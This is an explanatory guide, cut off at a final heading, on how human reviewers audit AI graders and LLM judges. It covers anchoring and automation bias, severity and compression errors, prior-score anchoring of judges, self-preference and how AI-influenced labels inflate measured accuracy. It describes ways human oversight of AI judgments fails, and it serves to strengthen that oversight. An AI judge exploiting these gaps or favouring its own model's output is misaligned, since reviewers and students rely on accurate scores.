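# Training human reviewers to audit AI judgments

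## What a human reviewer of AI grades does

An AI grader is a model or scoring program that assigns a score, label or verdict to a piece of work, and a reviewer is a person who checks the result. Suppose a student answers a physics question worth five points. The rubric (the written scoring criteria) allows two points for choosing the right law, two for the working, and one for the final value with its unit. The AI grader returns 4 out of 5, with a short rationale that the method and working are correct but the unit is missing. The reviewer must decide whether to keep that score.

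A reviewer can check the missing unit in a few seconds, but that covers only the point the program withheld. The four points it awarded may also be wrong. For example, the student may have lost a minus sign in the second line and another in the fourth, so that the final value came out right by luck. The reviewer would notice this only by reading the whole answer against the rubric, which takes about as long as grading it from scratch. Saving that time is a large part of the appeal of an AI grader.

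The same job exists outside schools. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now score the output of other software, and an LLM used this way is also called an LLM judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of ways such judging can mislead, reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to rate the relevance of Bing search results. For exams, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a process in which the model proposes scores and feedback, and the instructor remains responsible for the grade.

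### Four ways to arrange the review

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer sees the AI's score and confirms or edits it. The purpose is to stop individual wrong scores before they reach the student, and a person at least glances at every piece of work. Instructors who graded project reports with the reference metrics in *CoGrader* (2025) changed or overrode about 64% of the AI-generated scores and comments on average. We cannot tell from this figure how many scores were wrong, because it combines scores with comments, and an instructor may reword a sound comment. The drawback is that the reviewer sees the AI's score before forming an opinion, and experiments show that a visible score sways people.

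In blind scoring, the reviewer grades the answer without seeing the AI's 4, and somebody then compares the two scores. If both are 4, two separate readings support the grade. If the reviewer gave a 2, the answer goes to adjudication, which produces a final verdict when scores differ. Blind scoring can expose errors that a plausible rationale would have hidden, and it can show that an AI grader is consistently harsher or more lenient than people. However, the reviewer has to grade every answer in full. Some software supports both visible and blind review. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), the developers' own account of a grading platform, lists settings that let an instructor show or hide the AI's grade or require manual confirmation, so switching between the two kinds of review may only require changing a setting.

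When there are too many answers for a person to read, the program can pass on only those it marks as doubtful. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) scored 35–65% of short answers automatically, depending on the dataset, and sent the rest to human graders. Funayama and colleagues tune the confidence threshold on a separate set of answers to limit errors among the automatic scores, as summarised in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026). A cruder filter in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) first sends a person any answer whose AI score falls below a cut-off, because earlier studies had found AI graders more prone to mark right work wrong than wrong work right. With a strict cut-off, an answer scored 4 out of 5 would reach a reviewer, but catching an undeserved 5 would require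 a further screen.

Flags of this kind are informative. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), the typical gap between the AI's score and the official human score on one exam was 6.0% for high-confidence question parts and 17.0% for the others. On a second exam, however, accepting every high-confidence part that had no review flag would have meant accepting 1,724 of 1,898 parts. Of those, 87 (about one in twenty) were more than one point away from the official score, and a reviewer who looked only at the remaining 174 parts would not see them.

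A random sample closes some of this gap because it includes confident scores as well as doubtful ones. If a reviewer checked 100 of those 1,724 parts at random, about five would probably be more than a point off, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. With a sample of only 20, the chance of finding none rises to roughly one in three. Either sample gives the reviewer an estimate of how common the discrepancies are but leaves nearly all 87 of them undetected.

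### Correcting a score and measuring the grader

A human reviewer estimates how often the AI grader is wrong, by how much and in which direction, so that somebody can decide whether to use it at all. People often confuse this with correction, which is the separate job of checking whether a particular student's 4 is right.

Suppose an AI grader scores 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who can see the scores corrects 8 of the errors and misses the other 12. The review has given 8 students the right grade. But if someone then compares the AI's scores with the reviewed ones, they will find that 92 match and may report that the AI grader is 92% accurate, when its true accuracy is 80%. This comparison counts every error the reviewer missed as a correct score, so careless reviewing makes the AI grader look more accurate than it is.

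Human scores used for measurement must not be influenced by the AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks relied strongly on an LLM's suggestions, and that using the resulting labels to evaluate LLMs significantly raised their measured performance. Agreement among several reviewers does not rule out this influence, since they may agree because they saw the same suggestion, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues note in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Dietz and colleagues call uncritical approval of AI labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and propose testing for it by having people label the same material twice, once entirely by hand and once by verifying the AI's labels. The difference between the two sets shows how much the AI's labels swayed them.

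They also give an example of how wrong a measurement can be without independent human labels. They took the results of search systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign, reordered them with an LLM judge called Umbrela, and then used the same judge's labels to score the new order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1. On labels from human assessors, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The error came from a judge grading its own choices. No human reviewer was involved, but exposing the error required human labels made without the judge.

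Blind human scores have their own faults. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* agrees that grading before seeing the AI's grade removes its influence, but argues that people are bad at reducing a long answer and a complex rubric to one number. They overlook things, interpret the same rubric differently, and change their criteria while grading. These faults are a good reason to have more than one person score blind, but they don't make AI-influenced scores more reliable, because those scores contain both the human faults and the AI's errors.

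Scores collected for measurement can be reused for correction, but not the reverse. If a reviewer scores blind and writes down a 2, somebody can later reveal the AI's 4 and settle the difference. A score that the reviewer edited with the 4 in view can never serve as an independent measurement. Such edits can also do harm if developers feed them back to the AI grader as examples, since *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that the AI's influence on the reviewer then contaminates the signal meant to correct the AI.

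### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring, in which a number or answer seen first pulls a later judgment toward it, may partly explain why a competent reviewer would let 12 wrong scores out of 20 pass. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

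People can also create their own anchors. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw it written as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 for those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers, which gave a higher result in the descending order, and adjusted too little from there. This suggests that blind scoring removes only the anchor that comes from the AI. A reviewer's hasty impression of an essay's first lines could still act as an anchor.

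The wheel experiment applies only partly to grade review. The wheel's number was no evidence of the right answer, but a decent AI grader's score is some evidence of the right grade, so a reviewer who wavers between 3 and 4 may do well to lean towards the AI's 4. The reviewer also has the student's work and a rubric, and does not have to guess. The experiment makes it likely that seeing the AI's score will move a reviewer's grade towards it, but doesn't show by how much.

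Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it from fields such as aviation: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. A reviewer of grades can make the first error by skipping a confident score because the program didn't flag it. The reviewer can make the second by noticing that a student lost a minus sign but approving the program's score of 4 anyway, assuming the program must have allowed for the mistake.

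Automation bias differs from anchoring in that it depends on the output coming from a machine, whereas a wheel of fortune can anchor even people who don't trust it. The two are hard to separate in a single review, because either could produce either of the scores in the following example. A reviewer who would have given 2 but gives 3 after seeing the AI's 4 looks anchored, while one who drops a well-founded 2 and adopts the 4 looks more like they have automation bias.

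Counting such cases requires a record of what the person thought beforehand. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, had one because medical experts estimated the tumour cell percentage in tissue samples first without AI advice and then with it. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. The change corrected an initial error in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgment in 38. The study reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher, because the 560 also include all the assessments in which it was right.

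### Undercorrection and overcorrection

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Undercorrection is leaving a wrong AI verdict unchanged, and overcorrection is changing a correct one.

| | The AI's score is right | The AI's score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer keeps it | correct decision | undercorrection |
| Reviewer changes it | overcorrection | correct decision |

Beck and colleagues turn each error into a rate. The undercorrection rate $u$ is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the overcorrection rate $o$ is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. If the AI grader is wrong in a share $e$ of all cases, and if every wrong score that the reviewer changes ends up right (a generous assumption, since a reviewer can also replace a wrong 4 with a wrong 2), then the share of wrong scores after the review is

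$$w = e\,u + (1-e)\,o.$$

The formula shows why distrusting every AI score also fails. Suppose an AI grader gets 10 of 200 scores wrong. A very suspicious reviewer corrects all 10, so $u = 0$, but also changes one in ten of the 190 right scores. The review raises the number of wrong scores from 10 to 19. The better the AI grader, the more right scores there are to spoil, so the less suspicious a reviewer should be. A reviewer who throws out every AI score and grades afresh makes the usual human errors and gets no benefit from the AI grader.

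One finding seems to contradict this. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI overcorrected more often, but they missed so many fewer errors that they did better overall. However, the researchers had put errors in four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results, and suspicion is bound to help when errors are that common. If the suspicious reviewer from the last paragraph checked 70 scores with the same error rate, 40 would be wrong before the review and only 3 after it. The finding doesn't show that sceptics would also be better at reviewing an AI grader that errs one time in twenty.

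Too little trust is sometimes the more common error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, with the general public on a decision task with AI advice, unrelated to grading. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, but both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Whatever made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice did not seem to make them similarly more willing to accept right advice. This is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, distinguish the amount of trust from appropriate reliance, which means telling right advice from wrong in each case and acting accordingly.

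Calculating either rate requires knowing the right score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, point out that for many decisions under human oversight the unbiased, true outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify. This is often the case with essays, since one experienced grader may defend a 3 and another a 4 for the same work. An organisation can still test its reviewers with seeded cases, which are items whose correct verdict experts have settled in advance. It mixes them into the ordinary work and counts how many wrong scores a reviewer keeps and how many right ones the reviewer changes.

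## Comparisons of AI graders with independent human scores: which errors to look for

Knowing how AI graders tend to go wrong helps reviewers read more closely where errors are likely, and helps an organisation plant realistic errors among its seeded cases. Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from comparing AI scores with blind human scores of the same work. Overall accuracy varies widely in these comparisons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies, and in the 38 for which they recorded kappa, it ranged from 0.00 (no better than chance) to 0.97 (nearly perfect agreement). An accuracy figure from one school is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another. The kinds of error are more consistent across studies, although their size and even their direction vary.

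Anyone who reads a single answer against the rubric can spot some grading errors, but not all of them. For example, if an AI grader scores every essay five points too low, a reviewer can't tell from any one essay, because a sensible person could defend a 58 as easily as a 63.

### Errors in a single piece of work

Suppose a biology question is worth 6 points. The rubric gives 2 points for describing the trend in a table of plant growth, 2 for explaining it (but only if the answer quotes a number from the table), 1 for naming a limitation of the experiment and 1 for proposing a follow-up. The AI grader gives the answer a 4, with the rationale that the trend, the explanation and the follow-up are all sound, but the student names no limitation.

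The points in the rationale add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which does not match the score the AI grader gave. The AI grader also missed evidence. The student's last sentence says that three plants per pot are too few, which is a limitation and should have earned a point. Finally, the AI grader ignored a line of the rubric, because the explanation quotes no figure from the table and should earn no points. The correct score is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4.

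The total was correct only by luck. The student would have read, wrongly, that a limitation was missing, and would not have learned about the missing figure. A reviewer who checked only the total would have missed both errors.

In real marking too, a reasonable total can hide errors in the marks for individual criteria. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, with four different ways of prompting. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100, and every combination of model and prompt gave an average overall mark within 7.3 points of that. The gaps on individual criteria were much larger. One combination averaged 16.1 points above the human marks for "Content", and another averaged 8 points below them for "Presentation". On individual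 essays, the AI's mark for "Organisation" ranged from 37 points below the human mark to 40 above it. A reviewer who has sub-scores should therefore check some of them against the text, even when the total looks reasonable.

### Errors that show only across a batch

Severity is how harshly a grader scores on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of 12 LLMs on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, but no independent party has confirmed when, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

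On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human reference, while the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same essays 189 points below it. Despite this 219-point difference, the two models' scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53). Correlation depends on how similarly two graders spread and order the essays, so taking 150 points off every essay would leave it unchanged. An AI grader can therefore correlate reasonably well with human graders and still score essays low enough to fail half a class.

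This nearly happened at a pass mark of 600. With Amazon's Nova Lite, which graded harshly, 56% of all essays passed by the human reference but failed by the AI's score. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it from the model's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. Correcting the average error is well worth doing, but it still left about a quarter of the essays wrongly passed or failed.

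People differ in severity too, but trained people seem to differ much less. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 American school essays in four sets, each essay scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of the 11 LLMs that scored these essays spanned 15–33% of it, depending on the set. Comparing 11 graders with two exaggerates the contrast, because a larger group will usually contain more extreme members. A fairer comparison, using standard deviations, still put the LLMs' spread at 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters.

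Reviewers cannot assume in advance that an AI grader will be harsher or more lenient than human markers. Eleven of the 12 models in the Brazilian part of the audit were harsher than the human reference, while nearly all the ChatGPT set-ups that Kay and colleagues tried were more generous than the human markers. Sunkavalli found that paraphrasing the English rubric considerably changed the ranking of the models from harsh to lenient, though paraphrasing the Portuguese one changed it little. To check for this error, reviewers can draw a random sample of essays, have people score it blind with the same rubric, and compare the average human and AI scores. In the audit, adjusting the average using 10 such essays removed most of the error that this kind of adjustment could remove, and going from 30 to 100 essays gained little more.

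#### Compression towards the middle

An AI grader can have exactly the right average and still give nearly everyone a similar mark. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked for students' degrees, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them too. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the remaining 608.

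When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the AI marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. The models marked work about 11.6 points too high if people had given it less than 50, and about 11.9 points too low if people had given it a First (70 or above). For work that people had marked between 60 and 64, the average error was under 2 points. The researchers told the models not to bunch their marks in the middle, but this improved none of them. Kay and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same pattern. They estimated that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80.

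If an AI grader compresses marks toward the middle of the scale, reviewers should check middling marks too. Much of the very weak and very strong work will have received a mark such as 64, so the common routine of double-checking fails and very high marks will miss it.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI grader were perfect, because of regression to the mean. An essay gets one of a person's lowest marks partly because it is weak and partly because that person happened to mark it harshly, so it will tend to score higher on a second reading. Essays with the highest marks will tend to score lower. Both university studies had only one human mark for each piece of work, so they cannot fully separate this effect from real compression.

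In this invented example, two blind readers and an AI grader score the same 40 essays, and the reviewer sorts the essays by the first reader's score.

| Essays, sorted by first reader | First reader's average | Second reader's average | AI grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10 | 48 | 52 | 59 |
| Middle 20 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Highest 10 | 76 | 72 | 65 |

The AI grader scores work at the bottom 11 points higher than the first reader does, and work at the top 11 points lower. Compared with the second reader, whose scores were not used for the sorting, the gap is only 7 points at each end. Those 7 points are compression, meaning that the AI grader's scores are too close to the middle, and the other 4 are regression to the mean. All three graders average 62 over the whole batch, so a check of severity alone would have missed the compression.

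Sunkavalli ran the same kind of test on the American essays. Compression was still clear in two of the four sets and absent in another. It reversed in a set of long narratives, where the models exaggerated the differences between weak and strong work. A reviewer should expect compression but should not correct for it by moving marks away from the middle before testing the AI grader on local work.

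#### Why a second AI grader is a weak check

A second model's agreement is not enough to confirm an AI grader's mark, because the two models may share a bias. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, three models from different companies all erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 18.8%. The models also agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they matched the human marks worst.

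Rescoring with the same model helps even less. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them steadier but did not bring them closer to the human scores. Corsi and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was and found the answers uninformative, unlike the confidence flags on the physics exams in the previous section. Only a local test can show whether such a flag is useful.

#### Length and fluent style

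*AI in university assessment*, a University of Cambridge summary of earlier results on the same psychology assignments, lists essay length among the surface features to which AI marks were oversensitive. A later, more detailed analysis by Corsi and colleagues complicates this. They measured 33 features of each text, from word count to spelling errors, and condensed them into six components. The component for length and density of information predicted the human marks as strongly as the AI marks. A one-unit increase went with 0.98 more points from people and 0.84 more from the AI graders.

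The AI graders differed from the human graders in favoring complex sentences. The component for sentence complexity and readability raised the AI marks by 0.34 points per unit but had practically no relation to the human marks (0.01 points). Together, the six components and the student's university explained 38.5% of the variation in the AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. The 38.5% is for the average of the three models' marks, and averaging removes noise, but the same factors still explained at least 32% of the variation in each model's marks.

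These are correlations, and long essays may often be better essays. The 0.34 points are also small compared with an 11-point compression error. To check a single essay, a reviewer can take an elaborate paragraph that the AI grader praised, restate it in one plain sentence, and ask which line of the rubric that sentence satisfies. This also guards against the reviewer's own preference for length, which a comparison with human marks would never reveal.

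#### One impression across several sub-scores

When a grader likes an essay overall, that impression can raise every sub-score, so a well-argued essay may get a high mark for referencing even though it has no references. Psychometricians call this the halo effect. It is hard to see in one essay because the student may be good at everything. Across a batch, it makes the sub-scores correlate more strongly than the students' abilities can explain.

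Sunkavalli first compared LLM scores on Brazilian essays with human scores on American ones, and the results suggested that the models might have more halo than trained people. But when models and people scored the same American essays on the same traits, no model had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Asking for each criterion in a separate request, instead of all at once, looks promising as a remedy. In a test with six inexpensive models and 125 essays, it cut the median measure of halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

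A reviewer who suspects a halo effect can re-score one criterion across a series of essays without looking at the other sub-scores. If the AI grader's marks for referencing follow its marks for argument rather than the actual references, the sub-scores are of little use as feedback.

#### Shifts after a model update

Companies often replace their models, so a school's AI grader may change versions halfway through a marking period. All five pairs of older and newer models in Sunkavalli's audit differed in severity. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The smallest change was 19 points. The direction varied even within the Sonnet family, where moving from 4 to 4.5 had raised scores by 45. If Sonnet 4.5 graded the first half of a class and Sonnet 4.6 graded the second, the second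 half would appear to write much worse.

Reviewers can detect such a change with little work. They keep a fixed set of essays, run them through the AI grader before and after an update, and compare the two scores for each essay. With 20 essays, this test would have caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100 essays. Reviewers need human-scored essays only to find out whether the new version is better.

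### What was in the AI grader's input

Reviewers usually see the student's work and the AI's score, but they rarely see everything else the software sent to the model. Some of the errors come from that additional input.

An earlier score can anchor an AI grader much as the AI grader's score can anchor a reviewer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, and attempted 192,000 evaluations in total. In the baseline condition, the model received the task, the text and the rubric. In the anchored condition, it also received a short note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score below 4. The researchers drew that score at random, so it contained no information about the text.

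Scores fell for seven of the eight models. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while scores from Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. Because many of the texts were close to the threshold of 4, even these small drops reduced the share of texts that reached it by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. The large number of evaluations makes the averages precise for these 20 texts, but 20 texts is a small sample, and the effect was much weaker for code reviews than for the other kinds of writing.

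The model may have reacted partly to being told that the text had failed before, not only to the score itself. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, a previous score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as a 3.9 did. On a summary, though, lower previous scores led to lower new ones. Every previous score was low, so the experiment doesn't show whether a previous 5 would raise a new score.

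Wrong labels had a similar effect on real cases. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to review 222 items that an earlier model had misclassified in a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it was not given the old label and 11.3% when it was. A school that handles appeals by sending the work back to an AI grader with the first score attached should expect the grader to favor that score in the same way.

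Telling the model to ignore the old verdict worked in only some tests. On the summary, the drop was 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one, and asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 0.63. In another test with the company's data, a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but a warning prevented the drop. Leaving the old score out of the input is simpler and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

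The input can also include other students' essays. When Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the rubric and the essays, one after another in the same chat, its average marks were about 7 points above the human ones for both versions of the model. With the same materials but without the running chat, one version averaged 1.2 points above the human marks and the other 3.6 below. The marks from the running chat were also the most compressed. The researchers could not explain the rise, and they didn't test whether later essays got higher marks. Until someone does, it is safer to use a new chat for each essay.

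The answer key is worth checking too. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human marking of physics work and included a condition with a false solution. A department can adapt this by putting a deliberate mistake into the key for a few test answers. If the AI grader then penalises correct work, an accidental mistake in a real key would make it do the same to a whole class, and every rationale would look consistent with the key.

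#### Order and authorship

LLM judges often compare two answers and pick the better one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which swapping the position of the answers easily changed the verdict. A reviewer can measure this without human scores by running every pair in both orders. Suppose the winner changes in 20 of 100 pairs. If one answer in each pair really is better, the judge was wrong once on each of those 20 pairs, so at least 20 of its 200 verdicts (10%) are errors. It may also have been wrong in both orders on some of the other 80 pairs. A person should review the 20 pairs where the winner changed.

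In their own experiments, Li, Dou and colleagues had models score one answer at a time. They reversed or shuffled the descriptions of the five score levels in the rubric, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. Across five models and two sets of human-scored answers (2,780 and 2,001 answers), these changes moved the correlation with the human scores by less than 0.05, upward about as often as downward. Such changes are worth avoiding mid-batch, but they look like a minor problem compared with severity.

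The same article describes self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text that its own model produced. To check for it, the reviewer needs to know which model wrote each answer. Suppose an AI grader scores its own model's answers 0.4 points higher than blind human scorers do, and other models' answers 0.1 points higher. The 0.1 is general leniency, and the remaining 0.3 suggests self-preference. Self-preference could also affect schools, because many students now write with a chatbot that may be built on the same model as the AI grader. Without a record of which chatbot each student used, a school can't run this comparison and should be careful about having a model grade work that students produced with it.

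### When the human score is the wrong one

All these comparisons measure AI graders against human scores, which are not very reliable either. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies of UK university marking in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In Sunkavalli's four sets of American essays, the second trained rater usually agreed with the first more closely than the best LLM did, but in one set the LLM agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.62. If a reviewer gives an answer a 2 and the AI grader gives it a 4, the gap alone doesn't show which score is wrong.

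When an AI grader and a human disagree over whether a single answer deserves a 4 or a 2, reviewers can check the scores against the text. Whoever defends the 4 should be able to point to the words that earn each point, and whoever defends the 2 should be able to name the requirement that the answer fails. Sometimes both can do this, and then the fault may be in the rubric. For a batch of answers, it helps to have a second person score them without seeing the earlier scores. A typical gap of 6 points between an AI grader and a human reader is less concerning if two human readers also typically differ by 6 points.

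Reviewers can also catch some AI errors without trusting either score. *Auditing the Judge* proposes collecting cases in which an LLM judge and people disagree, identifying text features that might explain the disagreement, and then editing those features in other cases to see whether the verdict changes. A reviewer can do this by hand on a small scale. If adding three sentences that say nothing new raises an essay's score from 61 to 66, the AI grader is rewarding padding, regardless of what the human marker thought of the essay.

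### The reviewer's checklist

For each piece of work:

- Read the work before the rationale, and mark the words that satisfy each line of the rubric.
- Look for evidence that the rationale calls missing. Then check the points that the AI grader awarded.
- Add up the points that the rationale implies and compare the sum with the score.
- Check conditions and exceptions in the rubric ("only if", "at most").
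- Check at least one sub-score by itself, even if the total seems right.
- Restate any long or elaborate passage plainly before giving credit for it.
- Where the software allows it, open the full input. Look for an earlier score, another student's work, a missing page or a mistake in the answer key.

For each batch:

- Have people score a random sample of at least 30 pieces blind, and compare their average with the AI grader's.
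- Get a second blind score for the sample. Sort by the first reader, and compare the AI grader with the second reader at the top and at the bottom.
- Read some work with middling AI scores and look for pieces that are much better or worse than that.
- Run a fixed set of 20 pieces through the AI grader at the start, after every update and after any change to the prompt or rubric. Use about 100 if a shift of 2% of the scale would matter.
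- For pairwise verdicts, run both orders and send the pairs that change to a person.
- Record which model wrote the work, where anyone knows, and compare the AI grader's leniency towards its own model and towards others.
- Keep a list of the scores that reviewers changed, with the reason and the direction. Ten corrections for the same reason point to a fault that probably affects work nobody has reviewed.

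## Experiments in which reviewers see the AI's answer first

A reviewer who knows which errors to look for may still miss them when the AI grader's score is already on the screen. To measure how much seeing the AI's answer influences people, researchers have to compare them with others who do the same work without seeing it. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a person who followed a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. The main experiments had people label quotes from group conversations, read mammograms or judge tutors' messages, so their results apply only partly to grading.

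### Labels with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues made the clearest measurement, using 410 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Most of them worked on 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination. For each quote, they ticked every label that applied from a list of 20, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three ticked it.

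A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw labels chosen by GPT-4. The first saw them in a line of text under the quote, the second saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from an AI, and the third saw them highlighted in the form itself. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with labels from another model, Llama 3.1 70B. They also ran a control group and a suggestion group on 200 quotes from Boston. The seven groups produced over 7,000 annotations, about 1,000 each.

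People accepted most of the suggestions. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the New York groups also chose. The control group never saw these labels, so its column shows how often people and GPT-4 agreed independently.

| How many of the five people had to choose a label | Control group | Groups that saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
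| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority of the control group, which did not see GPT-4's suggestions, would have rejected 60 of every 100 labels that GPT-4 proposed. In the groups that saw the suggestions, a majority rejected only 13 to 19. Seeing the suggestions therefore reversed at least two thirds of the rejections.

Some of these reversals may have been correct. Someone who has to consider 20 labels for each quote can overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. For example, the control group gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while the group with plain-text suggestions gave it to 19. Perhaps the control group overlooked 15 good examples, or perhaps GPT-4 understood the label more broadly than people do. The experiment can't show which, because nobody had independently established the right labels. Either way, a health department would draw different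 conclusions about why people got vaccinated from the two sets of labels.

Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. Much of the AI's influence may therefore come from ordinary anchoring or advice-taking, which a reviewer's distrust of machines would not remove.

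How the suggestion is presented may matter more. All five annotators chose a GPT-4 label most often (38%) when the software had highlighted it in the form. By analogy, reviewers may be more likely to accept a score of 4 if the grading program fills it in and asks them to confirm it than if the program prints it beside an empty box. The annotators did not review numerical scores, though, so this needs a separate test.

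Schroeder and colleagues expected GPT-4's suggestions to save time, but found no saving. The control group averaged 54 seconds per quote, and the groups that saw suggestions averaged 66 to 79. Some of the extra time probably went to rating the suggestions, which only the assisted groups had to do, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

The New York annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better. But their failure rate on the control questions did not differ significantly from that of the other groups, and was 11.6% across all groups. The researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answer. Each person answered only two of them, so the test could have missed a subtle change in understanding. Still, an organisation shouldn't treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence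 that they are catching errors.

### How influenced labels raise a model's F1 score

Developers often measure a labelling model by its F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's labels that a reference set confirms. Recall, $R$, is the share of the labels in the reference set that the model found. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high. A model that puts a label on every quote has perfect recall but poor precision.

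In an invented example, GPT-4 gives a certain label to 20 quotes. People working alone also give it to 20 quotes, but only 8 are the same. Precision and recall are both 8/20, so F1 is 0.40. Now suppose the people had seen GPT-4's labels first. They accept 9 of the 12 GPT-4 labels they would not have given on their own, and they drop 6 of their own 12 labels that GPT-4 did not give. Their reference set now contains 23 quotes, of which 17 match GPT-4's. Precision is 17/20, recall is 17/23, and F1 is 0.79, nearly double the earlier score, although GPT-4's labels haven't changed.

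The real results were similar. Measured against the control group's labels, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 over the 20 labels, and Llama had 0.44. Against labels from people who had seen the same model's suggestions, both scored 0.79. GPT-4's score on "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" started at 0.81 and didn't rise. The increase was generally larger for labels on which people and GPT-4 had disagreed more, so influenced labels hide the most disagreement where a developer most needs to see it.

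When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against human labels. Labels biased towards GPT-4's answers would therefore probably inflate Llama's score as well as GPT-4's, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Radiologists with right and wrong suggestions

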